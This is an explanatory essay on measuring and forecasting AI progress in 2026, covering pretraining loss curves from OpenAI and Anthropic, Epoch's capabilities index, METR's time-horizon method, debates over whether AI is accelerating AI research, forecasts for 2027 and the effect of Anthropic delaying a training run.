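METR later widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If we keep the old rate at 0.022, the wait would be roughly four to nine and a half months. The loss also cannot keep falling at the new rate indefinitely. From 0.76, it would reach zero in under five years, and a model would then predict every next token with certainty, which is impossible because programmers can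 write the same function in many ways.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curves on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that they go back to the first Claude model of 2023 and include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

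Each company measures its loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that research has sped up. Pachocki thinks the field could see another surge of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and Lorica notes that he expects AI to contribute to them. If researchers are finding better methods faster, with AI's help, the new rate could continue or even increase.

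OpenAI may instead have been catching up. The company put most of its effort into reinforcement learning from 2024, while chips, training text and network designs kept improving. When it returned to larger pretraining runs, it could use several years of improvements at once. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in March 2023, and about three and a half years later a model had reached 0.76. The loss therefore fell by an average of about 0.043 a year, which is twice the old rate but little more than a quarter of the new one. If it continues to fall at this average rate, it will take about 20 months to go from 0.76 to 0.69. The weaker break in Anthropic's curve fits this explanation, because a company that never let its pretraining fall behind would have less to catch up on.

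Toby Ord suspects that the measurement exaggerates the change. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov found some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among 19 models with public parameters, losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that code alone produced OpenAI's curve, but OpenAI's models may have shifted towards code more than the public ones did.

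Another possible artefact comes from the way models split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer on this sample of code, GPT-4o's loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. This would not by itself explain the steep fall since February, unless OpenAI changed the scheme again.

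Whatever caused the fall in loss, capability scores have not shown a matching break. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's similar index rose faster in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich tried to explain this by suggesting that models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to solve a problem. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so the scores reflect both abilities.

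Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025 nearly all of that gain could have come from longer and better reasoning while loss stayed flat, and in 2026 much of it could have come from lower loss while reasoning improved more slowly. The index would still rise in a straight line, even though the source of progress had changed. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less than its main research. If the explanation is right, loss falling seven times as fast does not imply that models' abilities improve seven times as fast.

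### Which abilities come at which loss?

In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of forecasting AI from trend lines, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. An earlier comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* raises the same objection, observing that an error of 0.80 bits per character on a standard test text does not explain why such a model is useful, when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy.

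The research record supports Yudkowsky on this point. Du and colleagues concluded that models with lower losses may have abilities that nobody can extrapolate from models with higher losses. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction because he published it in advance. But he described the abilities he expects in that range only as "transformative", so readers may later find it hard to agree on whether he was right.

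The loss at which an ability appears also changes over time. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a public model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation between models. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) did not require a lower loss. A model released in 2028 with a loss of 0.76 will therefore probably be able to do more than one released in 2026 with the same loss.

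Kaplan nevertheless calls loss an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with this, because it concerns particular abilities, not general strength. But a general forecast is of limited help to someone who has to prepare for a specific danger.

### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by starting from test scores. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, and estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. This lets Epoch AI compare models with no benchmarks in common, which nobody could do with Go and Dota programs. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a 20-point rise equals the gap between them.

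Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on the index has risen by an estimated 14 to 16.6 points a year, or 20 points every 14 to 17 months. Epoch AI did not find this faster trend on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

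METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to picture. METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model completes 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or that it can do every four-hour task.

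METR's first study, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster, but the estimated rate depends on the set of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). The revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours. The table shows how long a five-hour horizon would become after a year at each doubling time.

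| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 109 days | 10-fold | 51 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours |

A change of 20 days in the estimated doubling time, with no change in the models, therefore adds 35 hours to the forecast.

Uncertainty about the human times matters less for forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed attempts and the small number of people who tried each task. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts the date of any milestone by about three and a half months. The doubling time itself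 could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 models. It finds that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for models than tasks that take half an hour, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond half an hour. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the range below half an hour in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in horizons in those years may reflect the small differences in difficulty between these tasks rather than faster improvement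 in the models.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with the words "are getting harder to measure". It had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

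Both measures therefore mainly cover work that a program can check, so the fact that both show progress speeding up in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. Either trend can help an employer estimate when AI will be able to run a software project, but they are of little use for predicting when it will be able to choose which project is worth running.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Current forecasts depend heavily on whether AI systems have begun to accelerate their own development. In the most detailed outside study of this question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes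 most of this speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence allows several interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that research now runs at twice its old speed, and that every advance that used to take a year doubles the speed again. The next three advances take six months, three months and six weeks, and however many follow, the total never exceeds 12 months. This result depends on each doubling requiring the same amount of progress. If each requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes six months and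 the total time grows without limit. Shortages of compute could slow the doublings further.

Others dispute that AI caused the acceleration at all. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's acceleration was a single increase in speed and need not lead to another. Nostalgebraist adds that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because the agents were too weak then.

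dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a different shape also fits. In this version the scores jump once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. A forecaster who accepts it should count the jump once and extrapolate only the smaller increase in speed. Anthropic's own account of the first of these models, Mythos Preview, gives some support to this reading. The company attributed the identifiable gains to human research and said that it had interviewed the people involved, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It did not publish the details that would let others judge.

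These readings can all be partly true. AI might have added little to the jump and still account for much of the faster growth afterwards. The public data consist of a few dozen scores at most, which makes it hard to tell a straight line, a bend and a jump apart.

### Forecasts for 2027 and their critics

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. According to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Before the update, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

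Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the objections to METR's assessment apply to this forecast too. The case for 2027 requires only fairly modest assumptions if AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but it loses much of its support if the acceleration came mostly from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late. Kwa's far simpler model, published in February 2026, predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032. The five-year gap between these forecasts from the same year shows how much they depend on evidence from the past few months.

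Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a contrary view on the same day, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they doubt that capability sets the pace of AI's effects. In their view, people and organisations change more slowly than models do, which limits how soon the effects arrive.

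They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. METR's results on judgement and the record of reinforcement learning both support this view. The two groups therefore disagree less about loss and benchmark scores than about what follows from them. The AI Futures Project expects skill in checkable research to carry over quickly to nearly everything else. Kapoor and colleagues expect hospitals, courts and companies to adopt even very capable systems at their own pace.

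Both sides of this disagreement could be partly right. A company could automate most of its own AI research in 2027 without any visible change in national productivity that year. An AI laboratory controls its own computers and staff, so it can adopt a new model as soon as it exists, which few other employers can do.

### What a delay changes

A forecast can also estimate the effect of a decision. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

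A six-week wait can delay progress so little because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during it. Its researchers can use what they learn in December in the run that starts in January, which may produce a better model than a run started six weeks earlier. Competitors can also keep working. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days means little, but delaying one training run at one company clearly does not delay the whole field by the same amount.

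Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan sees three drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training text or the test format, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the second drawback. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet it could be highly capable.

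Ivanov's results suggest that a limit holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress if leading models behave like the public ones, since about half of the improvement happens at a fixed loss. The effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer lower their loss would put more of their compute and their best researchers into other ways of improving their models.
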